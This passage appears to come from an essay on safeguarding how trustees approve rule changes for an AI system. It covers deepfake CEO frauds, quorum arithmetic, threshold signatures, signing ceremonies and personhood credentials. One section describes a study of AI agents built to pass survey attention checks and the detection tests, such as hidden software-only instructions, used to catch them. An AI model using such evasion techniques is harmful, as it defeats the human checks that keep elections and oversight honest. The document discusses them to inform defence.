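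The problem gets worse when all the trustees rely on the same summary. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people who each have good reason to rely on AI can together lower standards for everyone. Each trustee might save an evening by reading only the summary, assuming the other six have read the change. The system whose rules are changing should not write the summary. A supporter and an opponent of the change could each write one, and trustees should read the full text before reading either summary.

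### Did the deceived signer authorize anything?

The case for holding signers to what they signed starts from what other people can see. The Bybit signers chose to press the buttons, and the wallet program was designed to execute any transaction with three valid signatures. If a signer could cancel an approval by explaining what she had believed, nobody could safely act on approvals. Holding her to it also gives her a reason to check what she is signing, and she is usually better placed to do so than the person who receives the signature.

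The opposing case is that people authorize specific actions. Zhou agreed to a transfer between Bybit's own wallets, and switching the data can't turn that agreement into consent to hand over the wallet. Otherwise a thief could create authority by lying to the person who holds it. The FBI calls what happened a theft, which would make little sense if the owner's representatives had authorized it.

American contract law divides these cases according to what the lie was about. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, a person who is deceived about the character or essential terms of a document has not agreed to it, provided they had no reasonable opportunity to learn the truth. A person who knows the terms but believes a lie about the reasons for them has agreed but may usually cancel the agreement. Molesini knew what payments he was ordering, so he would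 fall in the second group. Zhou's case is harder because he had a second screen in his hand and did not check it, though it probably would not have shown him enough.

English courts have been strict with people who sign carelessly. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow whose glasses were broken signed a document without reading it. She thought she was giving her house to her nephew, but the document transferred the house to his business associate, who then used it as security for a loan. The House of Lords held her to her signature. The lender had done nothing wrong either, so an innocent party had to bear the loss.

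The argument for protecting lenders applies much less strongly to the trustees' rule change, because no innocent outsider has paid for it. If a trustee's device signed a different text from the one she approved, the better view is that she authorized nothing, even if she was careless. Her carelessness may be a reason to replace her, but it doesn't count as approval. If she approved the right text because someone lied to her, her approval should stand until she withdraws it. Once the change is installed, her word alone should not cancel it, and an independent panel should decide whether the lie was serious enough to justify canceling it.

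### A signing procedure for one trustee

A good procedure makes these disputes less likely and leaves evidence for those that remain. For a single trustee, it could have four steps.

The administrator sends her the full text, with every change from the current rules marked. She reads it on a laptop that she uses for nothing else, and only then reads the two summaries. She checks any factual claim that matters to her decision.

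**Restate.** The signer meets the registrar in private, with no sponsors of the change or AI assistant present. She explains in her own words what the AI system could do under the new rule that it cannot do now, and what could go wrong. The registrar compares her answer with a list of effects that a supporter and an opponent agreed on beforehand. If she misses something important, she rereads the text. The registrar also asks if anyone has pressured her to approve, but does not judge whether the change is wise. Her explanation goes into the document she will sign.

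Restating helps, though perhaps only a little. In a trial that Aaron Fink and colleagues published in 2010, 575 surgical patients had an ordinary consent discussion, and some also had to repeat the key information back. Those who did scored 71.4 percent on a test of understanding, compared with 68.2 percent for the others. The trustee's explanation is also evidence of what she means to sign. If she says the spending limit is $10,000 and the text says $100,000, the registrar can stop the process before she signs.

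The signer waits seven days and may change her mind without giving a reason. Any change to the text, even a corrected comma, restarts the procedure.

She returns with her signing device. Her laptop and the registrar's computer, which runs different software, each compute a single hash of the text and her explanation and show it as 24 words. The registrar's computer is needed because malicious software on her laptop could show her one text and the hash of another. She checks that the device and both computers show the same words, then enters her PIN to sign, or the duress PIN if someone is forcing her.

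## Requiring several people, a call back and a delay

Even a careful signer can be deceived, and one of the required signers may be careless. So organizations add a phone call, a second approver or a few days' wait, so that a forger who fools one person still has to get past another. The extra check helps only if it relies on something the forger did not supply.

### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction. According to the South China Morning Post, the message seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but he joined a group video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. All of them were fake, according to police statements in Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

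The Hong Kong government said the fraudsters had probably made the video in advance from clips they found online, and that nobody on the call interacted with the employee. The forgery was therefore less advanced than many retellings suggest. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* adds that the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five accounts over about a week, totaling HK$200 million, or about $26 million. He discovered the fraud when he later checked with the company.

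The colleagues the employee saw all appeared in one meeting that the fraudsters had set up, so together they were no better evidence than one of them alone. The employee could still reasonably have felt that several people had confirmed the order. A call to London before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money. Even a call after the first would have saved most of it, since the transfers averaged about $1.7 million each.

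Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the fraudsters did not compromise any of the company's systems. He calls the method "technology-enhanced social engineering".

### Calling back

A call back to a number that was on file before the request arrived defends against a forger who controls only the incoming message.

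A forger may prepare for the call back by sending a routine notice of a new phone number, then asking for money a month later. A change of contact details therefore needs its own call back, to the old number. A forger can also persuade a phone company to move the number to a new SIM card, or set up call forwarding. If the stakes are high, the employee can call the supposed sender's desk phone through the company switchboard, or check with them in person.

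It is safer for the employee to ask the executive which payments they ordered, for how much and to whom, than to ask "Did you order a payment?", because an executive who ordered some other payment that morning may answer "yes". The executive seldom knows the recipient's account number, so someone has to confirm that separately with the recipient. At Fideuram, the account numbers came in the fraudsters' emails.

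### A secret agreed in person

A call back is sometimes impossible, for instance when the executive is traveling and has borrowed a phone. IFEC (2025), Hong Kong's investor education body, passes on police advice to agree on a secret code word beforehand. Cloning a person's voice doesn't give the forger that person's memories, including the code word.

Shared knowledge can expose an impostor even without preparation. In July 2024, someone convincingly imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, phoned another Ferrari executive about a confidential acquisition. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. But a forger who had read Vigna's email might have known the answer. A code word agreed in person and never written in a message is harder to discover.

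A code word loses its value once someone overhears it. The trustees and the administrator could instead each keep a printed card with 50 numbered words. The administrator asks for word 14, and both sides cross it out.

A forger can still defeat the card check by phoning the administrator while posing as the trustee and, at the same time, phoning the trustee while posing as the administrator. When the administrator asks him for word 14, he asks the trustee for it and repeats her answer. This works because the word, unlike a digital signature, isn't tied to a particular instruction. Trustees should therefore give out words only on calls they placed themselves.

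### The wire that a New York back office stopped

In November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment over a fraud that allegedly took more than $129 million from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names the defendants as Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. The press release's title says "Super Intelligence", but the indictment refers only to artificial intelligence. Police arrested the three in Spain and Britain between June and September, and the US has requested their extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

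The alleged method closely resembles the one used at Fideuram. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email from the supposed chief executive asking for help with a confidential deal, then a call in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller then referred the employee to a supposed lawyer, played by another member of the group, who said where to wire the money. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six victims' losses, which ranged from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company.

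*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa) quotes the email used in one failed attempt. An employee of a New York investment bank received it on October 8, 2024, through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. According to the indictment, the group deceived the employee into authorizing a wire, but the bank's back office stopped it. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) puts the amount at $2.85 million and reports that the operations department intervened at the last moment.

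Brinsa notes that the indictment devotes half a sentence to this and gives no reason for the stop. The back office may have had a strict procedure, or a clerk may have noticed an odd account number. The Rhode Island bank allegedly fell for the same routine a month later, and the indictment doesn't show what that bank lacked. Still, the back office had a clear advantage because its staff were looking at a payment and, as far as the indictment shows, none of them had spoken to the false chief executive or been told to keep a secret.

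The group apparently planned how to keep its targets from talking to anyone else. Prosecutors say Soall kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". If the employee asked whether colleagues had also signed the nondisclosure agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the answer was "not yet". Asking a colleague would then feel like disobeying the boss. A company can remove this awkwardness by requiring a call back for every large payment, including those the chief executive requests in person, so nobody has to decide whether to doubt the boss.

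A second approver helps to the extent that they judge the order independently. If the employee falls for one such fraud in ten, and a reviewer working from separate information misses one bad payment in ten, then one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If the reviewer only checks that the employee has approved the payment, one in ten still succeeds.

### The arithmetic of five out of seven

A quorum extends the second approver to a larger group. Suppose a forger tries to get a harmful change past the seven trustees and has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of them, independently of the others. There are 21 ways to choose five trustees out of seven, so the chance of fooling exactly five is

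21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² ≈ 0.00017.

Adding the much smaller chances of fooling six or seven gives 0.018 percent, or about one attempt in 5,700.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A single deception could fool everyone, such as a false summary that all seven read or a compromised website like the one the Bybit signers used. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the forger's chance of success becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00018, or about 2 percent, more than a hundred times higher.

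A quorum must also be small enough for genuine decisions to pass. If each of the seven trustees has a 90 percent chance of being reachable for a vote, at least five will be reachable 97 percent of the time, but all seven only 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷).

| Approvals needed | Forger fools enough trustees separately | Same, with a 2% chance of a shared deception | Enough trustees are reachable |
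|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 53% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.0% | 97% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 2.0% | 85% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 48% |

If shared deceptions are possible, raising the quorum from five to seven adds almost no protection and prevents half of all votes from finishing on time. Greater vigilance doesn't help much either. Cutting each trustee's chance of being fooled from 10 percent to 2 percent would leave the overall chance of a successful deception at about 2 percent. Halving the chance of a shared deception would halve that overall chance. The trustees should therefore focus on differing from one another, for example by using devices from several manufacturers and consulting separate experts.

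The 0.018 percent figure also applies only to a change that no trustee wants. If three trustees sincerely support the change, the forger must fool two of the other four and succeeds about 5 percent of the time. If four support it, he must fool only one of the other three and succeeds 27 percent of the time. A narrow vote therefore deserves closer checking than a unanimous one, even though both satisfy the rule.

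All these inputs are assumptions, and the 2 percent is the hardest to estimate because shared deceptions are rare and varied. The forger may also try again. A hundred independent attempts at 0.018 percent each would give him a 1.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the administrator should report failed attempts to all seven trustees instead of discarding them.

### One signature from several people

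The administrator can enforce the quorum by counting five separate signatures. A threshold signature scheme enforces it cryptographically instead, by requiring at least five devices to work together to produce a single ordinary signature.

The method starts from secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To let any two of three people recover a secret, its owner chooses a random line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each person a different point on it. For any five of seven people, the owner uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

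The toy private key for Schnorr's scheme was 7, with arithmetic modulo 11. The line 7 + 3z can split this key into three shares. Its values at z = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, so the shares are 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. The first two people can recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits that share equally well.

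If the shareholders put the key back together on one computer, however, a thief could steal it there. In a threshold signature, they combine their contributions to the signature and never assemble the key:

1. The first device picks the nonce 1 and publishes 2¹ = 2. The second picks the nonce 2 and publishes 2² = 4. Multiplying these gives r = 8.
2. Both devices hash r with the text and get the challenge, say 5.
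3. The first device computes 1 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 101, which is 2 modulo 11. The second computes 2 + 5 × (−1) × 2 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. Adding these gives s = 5.

The result is the signature (8, 5), the same one a single device with the private key 7 and the nonce 3 would have made. Anyone can check it against the usual public key. The devices can also create their shares jointly at the start, so the whole key never exists anywhere.

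The toy version is unsafe if several signing sessions run at once, because a dishonest participant can choose his nonce after seeing the others' and use their responses to forge a signature. FROST, a scheme that Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, prevents this by giving each signer two nonces and making their combination depend on the text and the group signing it.

Threshold signatures suit systems that accept only one signature, such as many payment networks, but separate signatures are better for the trustees. A threshold signature in Schnorr's scheme looks the same whichever five people made it, so an auditor could not tell whether one of them had already left office. The trustees would lose the duress keys for the same reason. There would also be only one public key, so an attacker who had a mathematical method for computing private keys would need to use it once instead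 of five times. Threshold versions of ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard, exist but are newer and less tested than ML-DSA.

### The election that one lost key undid

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, held its 2025 election for directors and officers on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts every ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key material, and all three had to contribute theirs to decrypt the result.

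Voting ended on November 16, but nobody could decrypt the result because one trustee, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The IACR called this an honest mistake, canceled the election and started another on November 21. Yung resigned as a trustee. The new election needed only two of the three trustees to decrypt the result, and the IACR gave the trustees written instructions for handling their keys.

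The association had a good reason for originally requiring all three trustees. Any group that can decrypt the total can also decrypt individual ballots, so with a quorum of two, two dishonest trustees could learn how members voted. Suppose each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing their key and, separately, a 2 percent chance of being dishonest. Requiring all three means a 5.9 percent chance of losing the election and a 0.0008 percent chance that dishonest trustees can read the votes. Requiring two brings both chances to about 0.12 percent. The IACR could repeat its election within weeks, but an organization that had encrypted its only copy of some data this way would have lost it permanently.

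Losing a key also does more damage when the key is used for decryption than when it is used for approval. A trustee can keep approving changes with a replacement key, but ballots encrypted under the old key stay unreadable, so replacement keys have to be ready before voting begins.

### Waiting, telling everyone and allowing a change of mind

A forger usually needs the real person to stay unaware until the act is irreversible. A waiting period with notice gives that person a chance to find out in time. Before installing a change, the administrator sends the full text and the names of the five approvers to all seven trustees, at every address on file, and waits a week. A trustee who was named as an approver but never approved the change can object during that week.

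Suppose a forger has faked all five approvals, and each impersonated trustee has an 80 percent chance of reading the notice in time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If only one approval is forged, the chance that the impersonated trustee misses the notice is 20 percent. The other trustees can reduce this risk if the notice names the supposed approvers instead of giving only their number, because a colleague surprised to see a trustee's name may call that trustee to check.

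The forger may also control the trustee's email and delete the notice. The trustee's silence would then help the forger, so the administrator could require each approver to acknowledge the notice through a different channel. This makes the process slower, and an absent trustee may fail to acknowledge the notice.

Banks are cautious about delaying payments because customers expect speed, but since October 2024 British rules have let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay would have been especially useful at Arup, where the employee uncovered the fraud with a simple inquiry, but too late to stop the payments.

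A waiting period needs a right to cancel, and cancelling should require less proof of identity than approving. A false approval could install a harmful rule, whereas a false cancellation only causes a delay. The administrator should therefore stop the installation if a caller merely sounds like one of the trustees who approved it, and then establish who called. If a familiar voice were also enough to approve an installation, the process would offer almost no protection.

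Each trustee can cancel only her own approval. If any one of the seven could cancel the whole change, the rule would in effect require unanimity. A trustee who suspects that someone forged a colleague's approval can ask for a pause of a few days while the administrator contacts the colleague. The rules should limit how many pauses each trustee can request, or a forger who can imitate one trustee could block every change.

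Delay is a serious problem when a fault in the AI system is already doing harm. An emergency procedure can handle this if it only lets trustees reduce what the system may do. For example, three trustees might be able to halt the system's payments within the hour, while restarting them would take the usual five approvals and a week. Trustees should not be able to suspend a safeguard this way, because the forger would then call his change an emergency.

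### People as parts of the protocol

A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages between computers. Designers often prove a protocol secure by assuming that people will do certain things outside it, such as comparing two numbers or keeping a card in a safe. Carl Ellison's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) proposes making those steps part of the protocol. It calls a protocol that includes people as well as computers a "ceremony", a term Ellison credits to Jesse Walker of Intel. A ceremony's messages include speech, what appears on a screen and objects that people hand to one another.

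The analysis lists every participant, along with what each one knows at the start, what they receive, how they respond and what they pass on. It then checks whether an attacker could read, change or invent each message. Ellison points out that some mathematically sound protocols can only be used in ceremonies that nobody can make secure, because they need people to do something they don't reliably do.

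For a call back, the participants are the administrator, the trustee, the phone company, the list of numbers and anyone who may edit that list. The people who may edit the list are easy to overlook, but if a junior assistant updates it whenever an email requests a change, a forger can send that email and the administrator will then call the forger. At Arup, the analysis would have shown that all the faces the employee saw came through a single link from the fraudsters.

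Such an analysis depends on an accurate account of how people behave. An engineer can read a program to see what a computer will do, but a person who compares numbers carefully one day may only glance at them the next. In the experiment with coding agents, most testers approved the dangerous command. A designer therefore has to measure how often people perform a step correctly, or arrange the ceremony so that someone else notices when they don't.

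### Signing the internet's root keys

The best-known working ceremony protects the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. The root zone, at the top of the system, lists the servers responsible for .com, .org and the other endings. Digital signatures let computers check that answers from the system are genuine, and the chain of signatures leads back to one root key. Someone who misused that key could make false answers about any name appear genuine.

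ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the root key in signing devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of them to sign the working keys for the coming months. The main roles are these:

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Carries out the steps and operates the equipment |
| Internal witness | Records the time of each step and any departure from the script |
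| Two safe controllers | One opens the safe with the signing devices, the other the safe with the credentials that activate them |
| Crypto officers | Volunteers from outside ICANN, seven for each site, each with the key to a deposit box of credentials; three must take part |
| Recovery key shareholders | Seven other volunteers, five of whom can help restore the key from a backup |

ICANN publishes the script in advance, streams the ceremony and lets outside auditors examine it. A representative of Verisign, which maintains the root zone, brings the keys that need signing and reads their hash aloud as a series of words, while the others compare it with the one on the screen. This check depends on people paying attention, but everyone in the room would have to miss a mismatch for it to fail.

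The crypto officers' quorum of three out of seven is lower than the trustees' five, but the officers are only one of the barriers. Three corrupt officers would still need staff to open the safes in a guarded building, and the cameras would record them. The officers are there mainly so that ICANN's own staff can't use the key in secret, and they don't decide what the root zone should contain.

ICANN has had to adapt the procedure. In February 2020, it postponed the ceremony for four days while a locksmith drilled into a safe that would not open. That April, the pandemic kept the crypto officers from traveling, so several of them sent their deposit box keys to staff in sealed bags and watched by video. The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of three to avoid repeating the arrangement soon. For that ceremony, the staff held the deposit box keys that the quorum was meant to keep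 from them, and the protection came mainly from observation. ICANN announced the change beforehand and held the ceremony in public, so outsiders could at least judge it for themselves.

The ceremony gives good evidence that people followed the steps, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the signing device, since no witness can see the calculation. For that, ICANN relies on laboratory testing of the devices.

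### Authenticating an order to launch

American nuclear forces have perhaps the most demanding procedures for checking an order quickly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described them in several publications. The president contacts a military command center, where an officer reads out a short challenge. The president answers with the matching code from a card nicknamed "the biscuit". The center then sends an encoded order, and launch crews compare its codes with the sealed codes kept in their safes.

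In an underground launch center, two officers must act together. Each squadron of land-based missiles has five such centers, and two of the five crews are enough to launch. The military keeps this number low so that a valid order will succeed even if an attack has destroyed some centers or some officers refuse. If each crew had an even chance of carrying out the order, at least two of the five would do so 81 percent of the time.

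In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The codes showed that an order had come through the proper channel, but not what state of mind the president was in or whether anyone had questioned the decision. The Air Force removed Hering from the course and later discharged him, arguing that a launch officer did not need to know what checks existed on the president.

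One argument for the Air Force's position is that a launch officer underground can't see the intelligence the president has seen. If each officer reconsidered the decision, an enemy might doubt that the United States would respond to an attack, and unelected officers would hold a veto that no law gives them. But Hering had found a real gap, because the president alone decides whether to launch. The system's many checks on the order, including the requirement that two people turn the keys, don't protect against a bad decision by the president.

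Officers may still refuse an illegal order. General John Hyten, who then commanded U.S. nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would do so and would offer the president lawful options. That helps only if the officer has enough time and information to judge whether the order is legal. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before the United States used nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general should certify that it was lawful.

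The trustees' arrangement reverses the nuclear one, since five people decide and one administrator checks. Like the launch officer, the administrator has no authority to reject a valid change as unwise. But a week's delay does little harm, so an administrator who thinks the trustees have overlooked a danger can write to all seven before the installation date, and any approving trustee who agrees can withdraw their approval.

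## Counting votes when one actor can appear as many

A registrar can meet all seven trustees in person, and the administrator can check their approvals against a short list of names. But suppose the AI system's 20,000 users elect the trustees online. A signature on each ballot would show that somebody used an enrolled key, but a person who had enrolled 500 keys under different names could cast 500 validly signed ballots.

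### What a vote needs

Each eligible person must be counted once, and nobody else may be counted. In most public elections the choice must also be secret and free. These requirements conflict. The easiest way to check that nobody voted twice is to put names on the ballots, which ends secrecy. A receipt showing her choice would assure a voter that officials had recorded it correctly, but she could also show it to someone who offered her $50 for her vote, or to a husband who told her how to vote. Voters therefore need a way to check their own votes that doesn't let them prove to anyone else how they voted.

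At a polling station, officials find the voter's name on a list, hand her one ballot paper and send her into a booth alone. She then drops the paper into a box with everyone else's, so the officials know that she voted but not how. An online election has no booth or ballot box, and often no official sees the voter.

### What a false crowd costs

Forged participation predates today's AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed rules that had stopped US internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Before the repeal, it invited public comments, as American agencies usually must, and received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, Arbel (2021) reported. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.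 Another 8.5 million came from a campaign by a broadband industry group, which reportedly spent $4.2 million on it (NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021)), or about 49 cents a comment.

Agencies could often spot such campaigns by their repeated wording, but AI can give every invented person a different voice and a consistent life story. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes online surveys. It gives an AI model an invented identity, including age, income and home state, and a record of its earlier answers, then enters each new answer with simulated mouse movements and typing errors. The program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that survey companies use. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first digits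 of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Writing as an 88-year-old, it reported having children but spending no time at their sports events, because they were grown.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a managed platform, which tracks each account's devices and behavior over months. One of them works for such a platform, Prolific, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, then looked for AI agents on seven platforms, using five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. These included checks for unnatural typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Between 6 and 41 percent of respondents failed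 at least one test, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 percent of people who took the survey in front of a researcher. Some of those who failed online were probably people pasting in text.

The tests also caught every commercial agent that worked alone from an expanded version of Westwood's instructions, so Westwood's conclusion that most detection methods are obsolete now looks too strong. But one designer, who knew the tests and could practice on them, built an agent that passed all four of the tests it was meant to beat. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, which is reasonable if the cheater only wants the payment. Someone who wants to choose the trustees may accept that cost, which would come to about $31,000 for 5,000 extra voters.

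### The New Mexico comments

The best-documented case of 2026 concerns an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI data center in New Mexico. After residents and elected officials complained that supportive comments had appeared under their names, the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had all 17,419 comments analyzed. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports that about 60 percent were copies of one supportive form letter, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses, and that about 4,700, most of them opposed to the permit, came from 17 addresses. One computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organizations, and several of those officials said they had neither written nor authorized them.

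Torrez blamed nobody and did not say that anyone had used AI. He concluded that many of the comments "cannot be read as a measure of public opinion" until someone verifies them. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion. A form letter may come from a sincere supporter who clicked a button on the project's website, and the 17 addresses may belong to a few forgers or to campaign offices where real people took turns at a laptop. Internet addresses identify connections, and people can share a connection or use several.

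Complaints are an even poorer guide, because most people never learn that someone has commented in their name. By August, the environment department had heard of only about 42 suspect comments, according to Source NM's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). The department now emails each commenter who gives an address and asks them to confirm or disown the comment. This helps if the forger entered the victim's real address, but a careful forger can avoid detection by entering his own.

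Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, which its board rejected by 7 votes to 5. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is less certain than its title, because it reports that nobody knows how the campaign used AI. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing of the messages. CiviClick denies sending anything without consent. Even if those five were a random sample, three denials would be compatible with a share of false comments anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

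An agency that only wants to gauge opinion could phone a few hundred randomly chosen commenters and use their answers to estimate what share of the comments are fake. An estimate is not enough for an election, because a few hundred fake ballots can change who wins.

### Personhood credentials, step by step

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential which shows that its holder is a real person without showing who. They leave the design open, but a common construction works like this:

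1. An issuer checks, at least partly offline, that the applicant is a real person who has no credential yet.
2. Her phone picks a secret number. The issuer signs it without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope through carbon paper.
3. When she joins a service, her phone hashes the secret together with the service's name. The result is her pseudonym there. The phone also proves that it used a secret the issuer had signed.
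4. If she tries to join again, her phone produces the same pseudonym, and the service refuses her.

Her pseudonym at another service is unrelated because that service has a different name. The two services can't link her accounts by comparing pseudonyms, and the issuer can't help them because it never saw the secret. In an election, the ballot's name replaces the service's name. Each voter then has one pseudonym per election, and nobody can use the pseudonyms to link her votes across elections.

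The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Schnorr's signature scheme contains a simple example. The phone sends r, the service replies with a random challenge e, and the phone answers with s. Only a phone that has the private key can answer reliably. Yet a record of the exchange reveals nothing about the key, because anyone can make an equally good record by choosing e and s first and then computing r, as the forger did in the toy example. The service can trust the answer because it received r before it chose e, but it can't use the record to convince a third party. A personhood proof uses the same idea to prove a longer statement, namely that the phone holds a secret signed by the issuer.

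Such a credential doesn't show that its holder uses the AI system, so the election would need separate proof of that. The credential would be useless for the trustees' own votes, because the administrator has to know which seven people are voting. Adler and colleagues assumed in 2024 that AI systems could not get around the best cryptography. Many anonymous credentials rely on elliptic curves, so after the findings of December 2026, an issuer starting today should want a post-quantum design.

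### How the issuer knows that an applicant is new

Everything above depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential. A state can use its existing records, for instance by offering a credential to everyone with a tax number. This is cheap where the records are good, and matching applicants to them takes only ordinary identity proofing.

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans applicants' irises with a device called the Orb and compares each new scan with those already enrolled. Checking a person against a whole population is far harder than checking her against her own passport. NIST allows face-matching software one false match in 10,000 pairs. At that rate, if 10,000 people had already enrolled, an honest newcomer would have a 63 percent chance of matching at least one of them, and the issuer would turn her away. With a billion people enrolled, even an error rate of one in a trillion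 would exclude about one newcomer in a thousand. Irises work better than faces because they have more distinguishing detail.

The computer scientist Bryan Ford wants to avoid both records and scans. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that people should have digital voting rights simply as people, whatever happens to their identity documents. It proposes "pseudonym parties," which rely on the fact that a person can be in only one place at a time. People gather at many sites at once, and the organizers close the entrances at a set time. Each person gets one token on the way out, without giving a name. Anyone who loses a token can get another at the next gathering.

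| Basis | What it takes for granted | Who may miss out | How to get a second credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government records | The state lists everyone once and invents nobody | People without papers, or afraid of the state | A second nationality, forged papers, a bribed official |
| Iris scan | The scanner sees a living eye, and its operator is honest | People with some eye conditions, or unwilling to be scanned | Fooling the scanner or corrupting its operator |
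| Simultaneous gatherings | Organizers keep the doors shut and hand out one token each | People who are ill, at work or caring for someone | An organizer who slips friends extra tokens |

Gatherings would be fair for 20,000 users spread over many countries, but they would probably be too demanding, which would lower turnout. Government records are the practical choice if nearly all the users have passports. Ford's method is more attractive if voters have good reason to distrust the state that keeps the records.

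### Who gets left out, and who watches the issuer

Any single method excludes someone, so Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials*, interviewed 23 people and found that their preferences differed by issuer and by the kind of data required, which also supports offering a choice. But if three issuers work separately, one person can collect three credentials. A limit of three is enough to keep large numbers of bots out of a discussion forum, but in an election it would let some people vote three times. To prevent this, the issuers would have to check applicants against one another's lists, which would sacrifice some of the privacy the credentials were meant to protect.

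The issuer's power is a harder problem. An issuer can refuse a critic a credential, or issue 200 credentials to people who do not exist. Because credentials hide their holders, nobody can check afterward whether those 200 people are real. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such systems, puts the question as "Who verifies the verifier?" Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, aim to give the field rigorous foundations, but their framework also assumes trusted authorities that attest to uniqueness.

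An election organizer can still limit the damage. Several independent organizations could hold shares of the signing key, so that none could issue a credential alone. They could also publish how many credentials they have issued in each country, for comparison with the number of known users. That would expose 5,000 invented voters, but 200 among 20,000 might pass for an error in the records.

### Idena and the rented person

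Even a perfect issuer can't stop a real person from letting somebody else use her credential. The best evidence of this comes from Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019 that promised each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same time and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. The puzzles kept bots out during the period studied, and the shared deadline made it hard for anyone to run more than two or three accounts unaided.

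*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces who controlled the accounts. Members earned between $2 and $14 per session. Operators, called puppeteers in the paper, recruited people to solve the puzzles, gained access to their private keys and paid them at most part of the proceeds. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40 percent of all accounts and the distribution of 48 percent of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 percent of the accounts. If voters with 40 percent of the votes act together, they need just over a sixth of the remaining votes to win a majority.

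Idena had tried to prevent the sale of accounts. It locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A seller who had kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. This discouraged one-off sales, but an operator who pays the same people every fortnight is renting their accounts, and both sides do better by continuing.

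The study has limits. Some of the pools were cooperative, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell a puppet from someone who has willingly left the details to a friend. Nikulin founded Idena and, like Berman, holds its tokens, though if anything this makes an unflattering finding more credible. Members had joined largely to earn money, and many may have cared little about voting on the network's rules, so people might want more money for a vote that affects their lives. Still, the Idena accounts belonged to real, distinct people who turned up for every check, so checking more often for a living person would have changed little.

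### Handing over a fake credential

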